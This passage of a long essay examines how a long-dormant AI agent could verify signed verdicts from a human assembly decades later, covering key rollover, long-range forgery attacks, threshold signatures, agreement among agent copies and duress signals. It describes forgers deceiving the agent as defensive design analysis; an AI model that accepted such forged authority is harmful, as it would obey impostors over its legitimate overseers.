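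This was only the second change since the root's operators began signing it in 2010. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the first took place in 2018, a year late, because some resolvers had started to report which keys they trusted and the operators needed time to investigate contradictions in those reports. Wessels and Arends also note that the operators had to give up a key made in 2023 because the hardware protecting it had reached the end of its support. Officers who keep a key for decades would face the same problem several times.

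Even in 2026, it was hard to find out which resolvers were ready. Wessels and Arends found the new key in more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys. In April, Huston tested from the users' side, with online advertisements that made browsers look up specially constructed names. Fewer than 20 per cent of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have the new key available. Huston doubted this result because the test relies on an error response that often makes software try another resolver. The resolvers' own reports, as APNIC's article notes, don't show how many people use each resolver. Some serve millions, while the one on Huston's laptop serves only him, so even an exact count of unready resolvers would not show how many people the change might cut off.

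There was no widespread failure on the day. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, summarises a 15 October statement from ICANN, the organisation responsible for the root. ICANN said the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, describes an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed names, and a router whose built-in software had only the old key.

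An operator in this position can get names to resolve again by turning off signature checking, but the resolver will then pass on forged answers as well as real ones. If the agent similarly accepted messages whenever its checks stopped working, a forger could get a message accepted just by breaking the checks.

The agent is worse off than most of these resolvers, which were running, had owners and had 21 months to receive the new key, and some of them still missed it. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still had the 2010 key, which the operators revoked in 2019. Anyone who had kept a copy of the secret half of that key could probably deceive those resolvers. For the next change, ICANN plans to move from RSA to elliptic-curve signatures, according to Domain Brief, so resolvers will need software that supports the new scheme as well as the new key.

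A resolver that was switched off at the start of 2017 and switched on again today can't use the 30-day procedure, because it has only the 2010 key and the current list is signed with a key it doesn't have. Its owner has to install the new key another way, such as through a software update. This is inconvenient, but it means the resolver doesn't have to evaluate a long chain of old signatures.

### Histories that never happened

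A dormant copy of the agent may have only the rollover statements to judge by. Suppose it went dormant in 2041 with the key of 2040, and in 2080 someone shows it eight rollover statements that lead to a new key, all with valid signatures. A forger could have bought the 2040 key from its retired holders, invented eight later groups of officers, made keys for them and signed the entire chain in an afternoon. This is a *long-range attack*, which uses old, once valid keys to build a false history that passes every formal check.

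The term comes from blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in agreement without a central authority. In a *proof-of-stake* blockchain, people vote on new entries in proportion to how much of the blockchain's currency they have locked up. People who have since sold their currency have little left to lose, but they may still have their old secret keys and can sell those too. Bitcoin instead uses *proof of work*, which gives influence to whoever does the most computation, so a false history requires as much computation as a real one.

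Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, classified these systems in the essay *Proof of Stake: How I Learned to Love Weak Subjectivity* (2014) by what a newcomer needs to know:

- In an *objective* system, the rules and the published messages are enough for a newcomer to reach the same conclusion as everyone else. Bitcoin is an example.
- In a *subjective* system, participants can settle on different conclusions, and a newcomer needs a lot of social information, such as who has a good reputation.
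- In a *weakly subjective* system, a newcomer needs the rules, the messages and one recent state of the record that is known to be valid. Proof of stake belongs here.

People who connect often enough have a recent state from their last visit. The copy that has slept since 2041 has a 39-year-old state, so it is effectively a newcomer.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, prove that ordinary cryptography can't remove this need. Their Theorem 10.1 applies under these conditions:

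1. The protocol uses proof of stake for *state machine replication*, which means keeping all participants in agreement on the current state of a shared record.
2. The setting is *quasi-permissionless*. The list of keys entitled to vote changes over time, and every honest holder of a key on the current list takes part.
3. The network is *synchronous*, so every message arrives within a known time limit.
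4. The protocol uses only *time-malleable* cryptographic tools. Roughly, this means that someone who uses them years later can get the same results as someone who used them at the time. Ordinary signatures and hash functions are like this.

Every protocol that meets these conditions is vulnerable to long-range attacks. Full participation and prompt delivery both help the honest side, so absent voters and slow networks don't explain the vulnerability. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also show that, with full participation, a proof-of-stake protocol can keep its participants in agreement as long as attackers always hold less than a third of the stake. But an honest majority of current voters does little to prevent a long-range attack, because the attacker uses keys that had stake in the past and doesn't need any current stake.

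The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the original key holders pass their stake to a group of successors, who produce history A. Years later, an attacker obtains the original keys and simulates history B, in which the stake went to other successors. The attacker plays all of them. In the other world, B happened and the attacker simulates A. Because the tools are time-malleable, simulated messages look just like the ones real participants would have sent. A newcomer who receives both histories therefore has the same evidence in either world.

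Any rule the newcomer follows must therefore give the same answer, or the same odds, in both worlds. If the newcomer picks A with probability *q*, the chance of error is 1 − *q* in the world where A happened and *q* in the world where B happened. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the newcomer is wrong at least half the time. This is true of more elaborate rules too. Choosing the history with more signatures, for instance, could favour the attacker, who can make invented voters sign every time.

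### From stakes to seats

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden write about blockchains, so their theorem applies to an assembly only by analogy. The analogy is close if the officers hand down their seats by signed transfer. A seat is like a stake, leaving office is like selling the currency, and a copy that wakes after 39 years is like the newcomer. If the copy knows only an old key and the signed statements it receives, it can't distinguish the real succession from a simulated one, even if every officer in 2080 is honest.

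The agent may be better placed than the analogy suggests, because a seat depends on more than signatures. Whoever a blockchain lists as the owner of currency owns it, and there is nothing further to check. An officer of the assembly took office through an election, which also left ballots, newspaper reports and people who remember it. An agent that can examine these traces has evidence that the theorem leaves out. This evidence is of uncertain value, since a forger who can invent eight groups of officers can also invent newspapers, and by 2080 that may take very little effort. Mentions of real events don't help much either, because a forger in 2079 also knows about the great storm of 2052. A text that describes the storm must have been written after it, but could have been written decades later.

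The attacker also has to get the old keys. Fifteen publicly known officers may guard their keys better than thousands of anonymous investors would. But the attacker has fewer people to bribe, and officers die and leave their signing devices to heirs who may not know what the devices are.

The officers would make the problem worse if they instead kept one public key for all fifty years and gave each new group fresh shares of the same secret. A forger who collected enough old shares from any one group could still rebuild the secret and sign a verdict directly, without inventing a history.

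### Ways out, and what each one assumes

Given the theorem, the founders might remedy this by using tools that are not time-malleable or by giving the agent information besides the signed messages.

If departing officers erase their shares, nobody can use them later to sign a false rollover statement. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden mention short-lived, or *ephemeral*, keys among the more exotic tools that some blockchain protocols use. The internet's root operators also plan to erase their old key, on 29 April 2027 according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Representatives of the wider internet community take part in these ceremonies, but they can't prove that no other copy of the key exists.

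The agent has to assume that enough officers in every group erased their shares. Suppose that ten of the fifteen must act together to sign, and that each departing officer has a 20 per cent chance of keeping a copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least ten copies survive from one group is about 1 in 9,000. A forger needs only one such group, so the chance over ten groups is roughly 0.1 per cent. If each officer has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a copy, the chance rises to 15 per cent for one group and about 80 per cent over ten. The risk could be higher still if the copies don't survive independently, because a signing device that makes automatic backups could preserve all fifteen shares at once.

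*Verifiable delay functions* are calculations that take a long time even on many computers, because each step needs the result of the previous one, but whose results other people can check quickly. Most use repeated squaring. In a small example, each step squares the previous number, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, so starting from 2 gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and so on. Real versions use enormous numbers. The officers could run such a calculation continuously from 2030 and mix each rollover statement into it. A forger who started in 2079 would then have to redo decades of steps in a year.

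This assumes that the forger's computer is not much faster than the officers'. In 1999 Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, set a repeated-squaring puzzle meant to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary desktop, and a team with specialised hardware expected to need only two months. If the officers ran their calculation at the pace Rivest had planned for, that team's hardware could redo fifty years of it in about three months. Delay functions also don't stop a forger who starts early, since someone who stole the 2035 key in 2036 could keep a rival calculation running from then on.

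A public record that is very hard to rewrite can provide more reliable dates. The officers could put the hash of each rollover statement into Bitcoin, where every block of transactions contains the hash of the previous block and takes a great deal of computation to produce. To insert a false statement under the year 2035, a forger would have to redo the computation for a block from that year and every later one. The agent would accept only statements with a timestamp close to the date they claim. A retired key would then be of little use to a forger, because a statement signed in 2079 couldn't get a timestamp from 2035.

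Timestamps can protect statements whose signature scheme fails later. If someone breaks RSA in 2045, an RSA signature timestamped in 2035 is still good evidence, because nobody could forge one in 2035. If the hash function starts to look weak, the officers can timestamp the old statements again with a newer hash function before the old one fails.

A timestamp shows only that a text existed by a certain date, so two contradictory texts can both have valid timestamps. Dishonest officers could secretly timestamp a rival rollover statement in 2035 and produce it in 2080. The founders can prevent this by tying each statement to a particular coin, which its owner can spend only once. The transaction that spends the coin would contain the statement's hash and create the coin for the next rollover.

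The copy that has slept since 2041 must also recognise the real Bitcoin record. It can compare the records it receives and choose the one that took the most computation, so a single honest messenger with the real record is enough. If it had only signed histories to compare, the real and forged versions would look equally good. But if the forger is the only messenger, the copy has to judge whether the record took enough computation to be credible, using standards from 2041. If computing costs halve every two years, work that cost a million dollars in 2041 would cost about $1.35 in 2080. People must also still be maintaining Bitcoin, or whatever record the founders choose, in 2080.

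The founders could instead avoid long sleeps, for example by having the copy wake once a year. If the assembly chose its next officers two years ahead and published their key at once, much as IANA keeps a new root key on standby for about two years, the copy would see the new key twice before it had to rely on it. The current officers would also have time to warn it about a false key. This assumes that someone supplies power and a connection for fifty years, and that the real officers can reach the copy each time it wakes.

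A forger also gets another chance to deceive the copy each time it wakes. If the chance of success is 1 per cent a year, the forger has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty years, and one false rollover is enough to lose the copy for good. It would help to stagger the wakings, so that a different copy wakes each month and leaves the others a signed note of the current key. A forger would then have to deceive many copies consistently for years.

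A copy that has already slept too long needs a *checkpoint*, a recent record of the true state from a trusted source outside the protocol. For this agent, it could be just a date and the hash of the officers' current key. With a genuine checkpoint from 2078, the copy can ignore all earlier rollover statements, so the keys of the nine earlier groups of officers become useless to a forger.

Defenders of proof of stake argue that a checkpoint requires little extra trust, because newcomers already trust whoever supplied their software, and the supplier can include a recent checkpoint with it. Resolvers that receive the new root key in a software update rely on their supplier in the same way. But the agent's software dates from 2030, and in 2080 the agent has no more reason to trust someone who offers an update than someone who offers a verdict. The founders could name three national libraries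 in advance and have the agent accept a checkpoint only when at least two of them agree, but this only shifts the question of trust to the libraries, which the agent would have to recognise.

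## Missing members, unfinished deliberation and conflicting verdicts

The founders have to decide how many of the assembly's fifteen officers must act together to sign a verdict. If the number is too low, someone who steals a few shares can forge a verdict, but if it is too high, a few lost devices can leave the assembly unable to send one.

### Splitting a key into shares

*Secret sharing* divides a secret among several people so that a set number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley each found a way to do this in 1979. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a quadratic curve, and so on.

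Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. The founders pick a random number, say 3, and use the line 7 + 3*x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. They give the three officers the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. The first two officers can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, because 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 2. The secret is the line's value at 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. One officer alone can't narrow down the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that officer's point. To require eight officers, the founders would use a curve that takes eight points to determine.

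If the officers pooled their shares to rebuild the key, whoever controlled the computer they used could copy it. With a *threshold signature*, each officer uses a share to compute part of the signature, and nobody rebuilds the key. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* illustrates this with RSA. In the earlier example, the secret exponent 27 turned the number 2 into the signature 18. Three officers could instead hold the exponents 5, 9 and 13, which add up to 27. Their partial results are 32, 17 and 52, and their product leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 55. The agent checks this signature with the ordinary public key and doesn't need to know that anyone split the secret one.

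This simple version needs all three officers, but more elaborate schemes need only some of the holders. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies one for Schnorr signatures, which usually use elliptic curves. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes one for the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. Hash-based signatures are harder to split because they lack the arithmetic that lets partial results be combined. Founders who prefer them could give the agent fifteen separate public keys and have it count valid signatures. The agent would then also see which officers signed, which an ordinary threshold signature hides.

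### How many officers should have to sign

Suppose each share has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen before 2080. As a separate calculation, suppose each officer has a 10 per cent chance of losing a share. If all these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Officers required | Chance that a thief can forge | Chance that the officers cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 1.3% | 0.000001% |
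| 8 of 15 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 10 of 15 | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.00000003% | 5.6% |
| 15 of 15 | almost zero | 79% |

A threshold of 8 makes the two risks equal. Founders who fear forgery more might choose 10 and accept a 1-in-440 chance of deadlock. But officers can also refuse to sign, so a threshold of 10 lets any six of them block a resolution the members have already passed.

The very small numbers in the table depend on independence, which election organisers rarely achieve. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira find that the *trustees* who hold shares of the keys that decrypt electronic elections typically all run the same software, supplied by someone else. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the election administrator kept the trustees' devices in safes, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives. A burglar who opened the safes could have bypassed the threshold.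 Swiss Post does better by running its four key-holding machines on four different operating systems, although its own teams appear to manage all four machines.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that all fifteen devices have a common flaw that lets a thief copy every share, the chance of forgery is at least 1 per cent at any threshold, even 15. That is about 300 times the figure in the table for a threshold of 8 and over 50,000 times the figure for 10.

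The founders could buy five devices from each of three makers. If a flaw exposes one maker's devices, a thief has five shares and needs the rest from the other ten devices. The thief has a 7 per cent chance of getting enough shares with a threshold of 8, and a 0.16 per cent chance with a threshold of 10. If a fault instead destroys one maker's devices, the officers have a 7 per cent chance of being unable to sign with a threshold of 8, and a 65 per cent chance with a threshold of 10, which requires every remaining share. So a threshold of 8 is better protection against a fault in one maker's devices when the founders don't know whether it will leak shares or destroy them.

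The members' vote involves a similar choice. If the clause requires two-thirds of all 150 seats, an assembly with 60 vacant seats cannot pass anything. If it requires two-thirds of those present, two votes could decide the matter when only three members attend. The clause therefore needs a minimum attendance of at least 76. With a minimum of 75, two halves of the assembly could meet in different towns and pass opposite resolutions. The signed text should also state how many members attended, though that won't show whether anyone kept the others away.

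### Passing the shares on

Over fifty years, a thief could steal shares one at a time until they had enough to recover the secret. *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, proposed a remedy in 1995 in which the holders periodically replace their shares without changing the secret.

In the small example, the officers can add a random line that passes through zero, such as 6*x*, to their existing line. The new line, 7 + 9*x*, still gives 7 at zero, but the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 5, 3 and 1. A thief who has the first officer's old share, 10, and the second officer's new share, 3, will calculate the wrong secret, 6. In *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for a different kind of shared-key service, every holder contributes a random curve that passes through zero, so nobody has to trust a single person to choose it. The holders must then erase their old shares, or a thief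 could still collect enough of them to calculate the secret.

A 10 per cent chance of theft over fifty years is about 0.2 per cent a year. If the officers refresh their shares annually, a thief has to steal eight in the same year, and the chance of that happening over the fifty years is less than one in a thousand trillion. A flaw shared by all the devices is then a far more important risk.

A similar procedure can transfer the secret to new officers. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes a method in which each departing holder splits their share among the newcomers, who combine the pieces into fresh shares. The threshold can change at the same time, for example from 8 of 15 to 11 of 21. As long as enough shares survive, the officers can also exclude a lost device and give its replacement a new share, which stops losses from accumulating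 over the decades.

Because the public key never changes, a copy of the agent that is inactive during every handover can still check the verdict, an advantage that key rollover lacks. But retired officers' old shares also remain a risk because the key is unchanged, so security depends on erasing those shares. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks designers to explain how their schemes could recover from gradual theft, but doesn't yet require a working mechanism.

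### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, lost the result of its election. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, a system that encrypts each vote. Three trustees each had a private key, and decrypting the tally required all three. Two trustees used theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his. Yung's expertise did not prevent this, although he had co-authored the 1995 paper on refreshing shares.

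According to heise online's *WTF*, the association seems to have considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December. This time any two of the three keys were enough, and the trustees had written procedures to follow.

If each key has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the old three-of-three rule fails 27 per cent of the time and the new two-of-three rule fails 2.8 per cent of the time. But the new rule also lets two dishonest trustees decrypt individual votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. In the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a reader suggested requiring three of five keys. That would cut the chance of failure to 0.9 per cent and still require three trustees to collude. Benaloh, Naehrig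 and Pereira mention a simpler arrangement, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on the left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

Without the key to the IACR's tally, nobody could find out who had won, but the members could vote again with new keys because they trusted the association's announcement. The officers of 2080 will use their key to sign a verdict. If they lose it, everyone in the hall will still know what the assembly decided, but the agent won't be able to confirm it. A second vote won't help, because the officers would have to sign the result with a key that the agent has no reason to trust.

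Someone who steals a tally key can read secret votes, but anyone can still check the published count, as Benaloh and colleagues explain. Stealing a signing key lets the thief forge a verdict. An assembly that holds an encrypted ballot needs both kinds of key and can choose a separate threshold for each.

Brandão and Peralta similarly ask designers to state a separate threshold for each security property. They accept schemes in which a dishonest holder can halt the work if availability isn't critical. The officers could tolerate an interruption if they could try again the next day, but not the permanent loss of too many shares.

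### What valid signatures leave out

An agent that receives a resolution with ten valid signatures may still be missing related documents. The members may have reversed the resolution that afternoon, or attached a condition in a separate document. Forty-six members may have signed a dissent alleging that someone miscounted the votes. Checking the hashes of the annexes won't reveal a document that the resolution never mentions.

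The clause can require the text to list every condition and dissent, or to state that there are none. An officer who wants to hide a dissent then has to sign a false statement, which is riskier than leaving something out. The assembly can also number its resolutions, so that an agent with numbers 41 and 43 knows that it lacks 42. But numbering doesn't reveal that the last resolution is missing, so an agent that has everything up to 43 can't tell if number 44 reversed number 43.

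Everyone could see that the IACR was missing a key because the election page listed all three trustees and showed which two had completed their part of the decryption. The assembly could publish a page listing its 150 members by name, with a place for each member's vote. An empty place would show that a vote was missing, but not why.

A *public append-only log* is a list that anyone can read and to which new entries can only be added at the end. Web browsers already use such logs to detect false certificates through Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began developing after the DigiNotar break-in. The log's operator reduces all the entries to a single top hash, as with the spare one-time keys, and signs it. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes can prove that a particular entry is included. Another short list of hashes can prove that a newer version of the log contains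 all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

A copy of the agent that stored the top hash in 2041 can therefore detect whether anyone has since removed or altered an earlier entry. But the log can't show that somebody tried to submit a dissent and the operator refused it. The operator could also show the copy a version that stops just before the reversal, or maintain two versions that agree up to 2041 and differ afterwards. Independent witnesses can make this harder by signing each top hash after checking that the log still contains everything covered by the last one they signed. An operator who wants to maintain two versions then has to deceive or recruit enough witnesses.

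The founders can rule that no resolution takes effect until it is in the log. Similarly, in some countries a buyer of land becomes the owner only when the land registry records the sale. Under such a rule, a reversal that never reached the log is not valid, so the agent needs only an up-to-date log to know that no valid reversal exists. To check that the log is current, the agent can have the operator and witnesses sign the top hash together with a new random number. However, the operator could now block a genuine reversal by refusing to log it. Using several operators could reduce this risk if an entry in any one log counted, but the agent would then have to check every log.

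The officers' signing devices could also record each use of the key, which would reveal a second verdict the officers had signed in secret. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira warn that someone who restores secure hardware of this kind to an earlier state (*rollback*) may be able to use its key without leaving a record.

### Two verdicts with valid signatures

Suppose the agent receives two verdicts, one to sell the reserve and one to keep it, and each has enough valid signatures. If *q* of the *n* officers must sign, the two verdicts carry 2*q* signatures between them. There are only *n* officers, so at least 2*q* − *n* of them must have signed both.

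With fifteen officers and a threshold of 10, at least five signed both verdicts. If the threshold is 8, the overlap may be a single officer, and if it is 7, two groups with no members in common could sign opposite verdicts. An honest officer would not knowingly sign both, so each officer in the overlap was dishonest, was coerced or had their share stolen.

This sort of conflict takes fewer bad officers than an outright forgery. With a threshold of 10, a forger who relies on stolen shares alone needs ten. But five dishonest officers could get five honest colleagues to sign a morning draft and the other five to sign an afternoon draft, then sign both themselves. With a threshold of 8, one dishonest officer and two groups of seven honest ones would be enough. If each share has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, as assumed earlier, a thief has a 79 per cent chance of getting at least one share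 and a 1.3 per cent chance of getting at least five. This is a good reason to prefer 10, even though 8 balances forgery against deadlock.

An officer may also have a legitimate reason to sign twice, because the assembly can change its mind. The signed text should therefore name any earlier resolution it replaces, so that the agent can tell an amendment to number 43 from a conflict between two different texts that are both numbered 43.

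If each officer has a separate public key, the agent can see who signed both verdicts. With a single threshold key, it can calculate the minimum number of double signers but can't identify them. Even if the agent can identify them, it still can't tell which verdict is genuine. Suppose twelve officers signed the order to sell, ten signed the order to keep, and seven signed both. Without those seven, the orders have five and three signatures, both below the threshold. Choosing the one with five would replace the founders' rule with one the agent had invented.

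### Comparing messages between copies

A copy that has received only one of the verdicts won't know there is a conflict. The simplest remedy is for every copy to send the others every validly signed verdict it receives. A faulty copy can't produce a validly signed verdict without the officers' shares, although it can withhold one or pass on a forgery. As long as one honest copy has the second verdict and can reach the others, they will all learn that two exist.

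Agreeing on a single course of action is harder when some of the copies may be faulty. Suppose there are three copies, A, B and C. B tells C that A voted to sell, but A tells C that it voted to keep. C can't tell whether A gave B a different answer or B is misreporting what A said. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signatures, copies can reliably agree despite *f* faulty ones only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 copies in total.

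With four copies and at most one faulty, the following procedure works for passing on A's vote:

1. A tells B, C and D how it votes.
2. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A.
3. Each of the three adopts whatever the majority of its three reports says.

If A is faulty and tells B and C "sell" but D "keep", then B, C and D each receive two reports of "sell" and one of "keep", so they agree. If A is honest and D misreports A's vote, B and C still each have two correct reports out of three. The copies can repeat the procedure for everyone's vote and then apply a shared rule to the results. Thirteen copies could tolerate four faulty ones among them, but would need more rounds of messages.

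Signatures reduce the number of copies needed. If A signs its votes but sends different ones to B and C, B can show C the signed message it received, and C will see that A voted both ways. NIST notes that agreement is then possible no matter how many copies are faulty, as long as messages arrive on time and the copies already have one another's public keys.

When a copy doesn't answer, the others can't tell whether it is asleep, cut off or destroyed. If messages can take any length of time and even one copy may have stopped working, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the copies will reach a decision, though procedures that use random choices can avoid this limit. The founders could name a date in 2080 by which every working copy must be awake and reachable.

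The founders also need to set the list of copies in advance and give each copy its own key. Otherwise an attacker who stole the agent's software could start enough new copies to outvote the originals. But a copy restored from a backup has the same key as the original. If the two receive different messages and report them honestly, the other copies will see what looks like one copy contradicting itself.

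Agreement among the copies doesn't make a verdict genuine. If a forger reaches nine of thirteen copies and the assembly reaches four, a majority vote will favour the forgery. Comparing messages is therefore more useful for discovering a conflict than for settling it.

### When a decision is final

The assembly of 2080 could make its verdict final by dissolving itself, if the clause says that no later body can amend the result. A waiting period before it dissolves would let members correct a hasty vote. Sweden's parliament, for example, has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The founders could require two votes on the same text, six months apart, with both entered in the public log.

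An instruction to do "what humanity concludes after reflection" needs a more careful definition of when the reflection ends. A fixed date is easy to write, but the reflection may need more time, and whoever is ahead in the final year has a reason to stall. The instruction could instead name a body that can declare the reflection closed. The agent could then authenticate that declaration like any other event, by checking its signatures and log entry. A majority that likes the current conclusion might close the debate early, so the closing vote should require broader support than the conclusion itself.

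The founders could also use a test of stability, under which a conclusion becomes final once it has won several votes held ten years apart. Suppose opinion is still so unsettled that each vote between two options is like the toss of a coin. Three votes in a row will then agree 25 per cent of the time, and five about 6 per cent. It takes eight votes, spread over seventy years, to get the chance of agreement below 1 per cent.

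Real opinions also persist for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right. Aristotle's society would have voted for slavery many times in a row. A stability test therefore can't show that people have finished thinking about a conclusion, only that the conclusion has lasted.

An interim conclusion is evidence of what the final one will be, but the clause gives authority only to the final one. The founders can still let the agent act on interim conclusions when it can later undo the action. For instance, the agent could lease part of the reserve for a year based on an interim vote, but could not sell it.

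If the founders want interim conclusions to justify irreversible acts as well, they must decide how certain those conclusions need to be. Suppose a mistaken sale would do 100 units of harm, and waiting ten more years for the final conclusion would do 10. Selling now is worthwhile only if the final conclusion has more than a 90 per cent chance of upholding the interim one. The founders should make this calculation themselves and write the resulting threshold into the clause, so that the agent doesn't have to rely on its own forecast.

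They might also say that the latest interim conclusion becomes the verdict if the reflection breaks down. This would save the agent from waiting forever, but it would give anyone who liked that conclusion a reason to end the reflection.

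## Verdicts signed under threat

If armed men force ten officers to sign an order to sell the reserve, the signatures are as valid as any the officers would have made freely. Splitting the key among several people doesn't solve this, because a coercer can force the head of an organisation to order the key holders to cooperate, or can threaten enough of the holders directly (Naccache, Pointcheval and Tymen, *Monotone Signatures*, 2001).

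A *duress signal* is a hidden mark that a signer uses to show that a signature was forced. It works only if the coercer can't detect it and the receiver both detects it and acts on it. In the best-known wartime case, the captors missed the signal, but the intended receivers failed to act on it.

### The radio game

In November 1941 Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which supported resistance movements in occupied Europe, parachuted the Dutch radio operator Huub Lauwers into the Netherlands. German intelligence captured him in March 1942 and forced him to keep transmitting. SOE operators put deliberate errors into their messages as a security check, and were supposed to leave them out if captured.

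*Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues, 2000) reports that Lauwers's check was to corrupt every sixteenth letter. His captors knew such checks existed and had three of his earlier messages. In two of these, the sixteenth letter happened to be the "o" in "stop", so Lauwers told them his check was to misspell "stop". This fitted the old messages, and they believed him.

London treated messages as genuine even though they lacked the right check. Lauwers even worked the letters CAU and GHT into his messages, with no result. The Germans used his radio and others to ask for more people and weapons, then met the parachutists on the ground. The operation, known as the Englandspiel ("England game"), lasted until 1944. The Germans captured 54 agents, of whom four survived. In less than a year they also shot down twelve British aircraft returning from the drops.

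Håstad and colleagues note that SOE staff in London were used to poor telegraphy from their agents and assumed that Lauwers had left out the checks by mistake. SOE's head of codes, Leo Marks, later said he had noticed that the Dutch messages contained none of the coding errors that agents elsewhere made under pressure. He sent one operator a deliberately garbled message that a professional codebreaker could decode but an ordinary agent could not, and got a reply. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but SOE took months to act. Reluctance to believe the worst and rivalry with Britain's older intelligence service probably contributed.

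Later that year two captured agents escaped, reached London and reported that the messages the British had obeyed for over a year were forged. The Germans had already sent a false message calling the agents traitors, so the British rejected their report and put them in prison.

A missing check was easy to dismiss as carelessness. Suppose London thought that the Germans had captured one operator in twenty, and that free operators forgot the check in one message in ten. A single message without the check would raise the chance of capture from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent, so carelessness would still be the likelier explanation. Three such messages in a row would raise it to 98 per cent if each lapse were independent. But if the lapses came instead from one free operator in ten who had never learned the procedure, even a hundred such messages from the same operator would leave the chance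 at about 34 per cent.

The agent will receive only one verdict, so it can't look for a pattern across several. It needs a signal that an officer is very unlikely to send by accident, which is a reason to have a device produce the signal instead of relying on the officer's memory.

### Devices that change their own keys

Håstad and colleagues named their designs after the German term for this practice, *Funkspiel*, or radio game. Many secure devices erase their keys when they detect a break-in, so the thief learns that the attempt has failed. A funkspiel device instead replaces the key with a false one, and the thief reveals the break-in by continuing to use it.

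Adapted to the officers and the agent, the simplest version works like this:

1. An officer's device and the agent start with the same secret number.
2. For each message, the device hashes its current number to get a key for that message and the next secret number, then erases the current one, as with forward-secure signatures. It uses the key to compute a short code and attaches the code to the message.
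3. If the device detects a break-in, it overwrites its current number with a random one.
4. The agent repeats the calculation from the original number. A wrong code means that someone has broken into the device.

The thief has the device and all its earlier messages, but can't tell whether the number inside was derived from the erased numbers. An officer under threat could trigger the same replacement by entering a second PIN, an idea from an earlier proposal for electronic cash.

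Here the agent holds the secret used for detection, and anyone who reads that secret can also compute correct codes. A public-key version avoids this. The device signs each message with a secret key and encrypts the signature so that only the agent can read it. Under attack, the device switches to a new, unrelated signing key. Someone who reads the agent's memory can tell a marked message from a clean one but can't produce a clean one.

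A third version is for a coercer who checks that the device's secrets fit its old messages. The device holds two keys and a long list of random bits that say which key to use for each message. Under attack, it redraws the bits for all future messages and leaves the past ones alone. Each forged message then has a 50 per cent chance of using the right key, so ten forgeries would all pass only about once in a thousand times. This is reasonable for a bank card, but the agent expects only one verdict, and a 50 per cent chance of missing a forced one is far too high. The officers could use twenty bits per message to choose among about a million keys, which would cut the chance to about one in a million.

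All three versions can raise false alarms. Someone who wants to block a genuine verdict could damage the code on its way to the agent so that the verdict looks forced. Håstad and colleagues recommend adding another layer of authentication around the message and its code, such as an ordinary signature made with a separate key. The agent can then ignore messages damaged on the way and treat a wrong code as a duress signal only when the outer signature is valid.

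### Checks held in reserve

Naccache and colleagues had passports and banknotes in mind. In the passport case, kidnappers force a government to hand over its signing keys, then test the keys and start printing perfect passports. Replacing every genuine passport would be very expensive, but the government can update the equipment at its borders. It therefore puts features that nobody checks yet into every genuine signature. After the kidnapping it publishes a stricter check, which the genuine passports pass and the kidnappers' passports fail. National banks do much the same when they respond to forgeries by revealing a hidden feature of their notes.

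In the simplest public-key design, each verdict would have six spaces for signatures. The officers sign the first four, each with a different key, and fill the last two with random numbers. The agent has the public keys for spaces 1 and 2 only. Under threat, the officers hand over the secret keys for those two and say that the other four contain filler. The coercer can confirm that the keys work but can't test the claim, because with a suitable scheme a signature looks random to anyone without its public key. Once free, the officers publish the public key for space 3. Every verdict they signed willingly passes the new check, and the coercer's verdict fails it.

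Only the officers can detect the forced verdict until they publish the next key. This suits an agent whose memory a coercer may read, but the agent must know that the new key came from the officers. They could commit to the keys in advance, as with a planned rollover, by giving the agent six hashes when they take office. Four would be hashes of real public keys and two of random numbers, and a coercer who read them couldn't tell which were real.

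A stricter check comes too late if the agent has already sold the reserve, so the founders could have the agent wait a year before it carries out any irreversible verdict. A coercer who could hold the officers for a year, or kill them, would still succeed.

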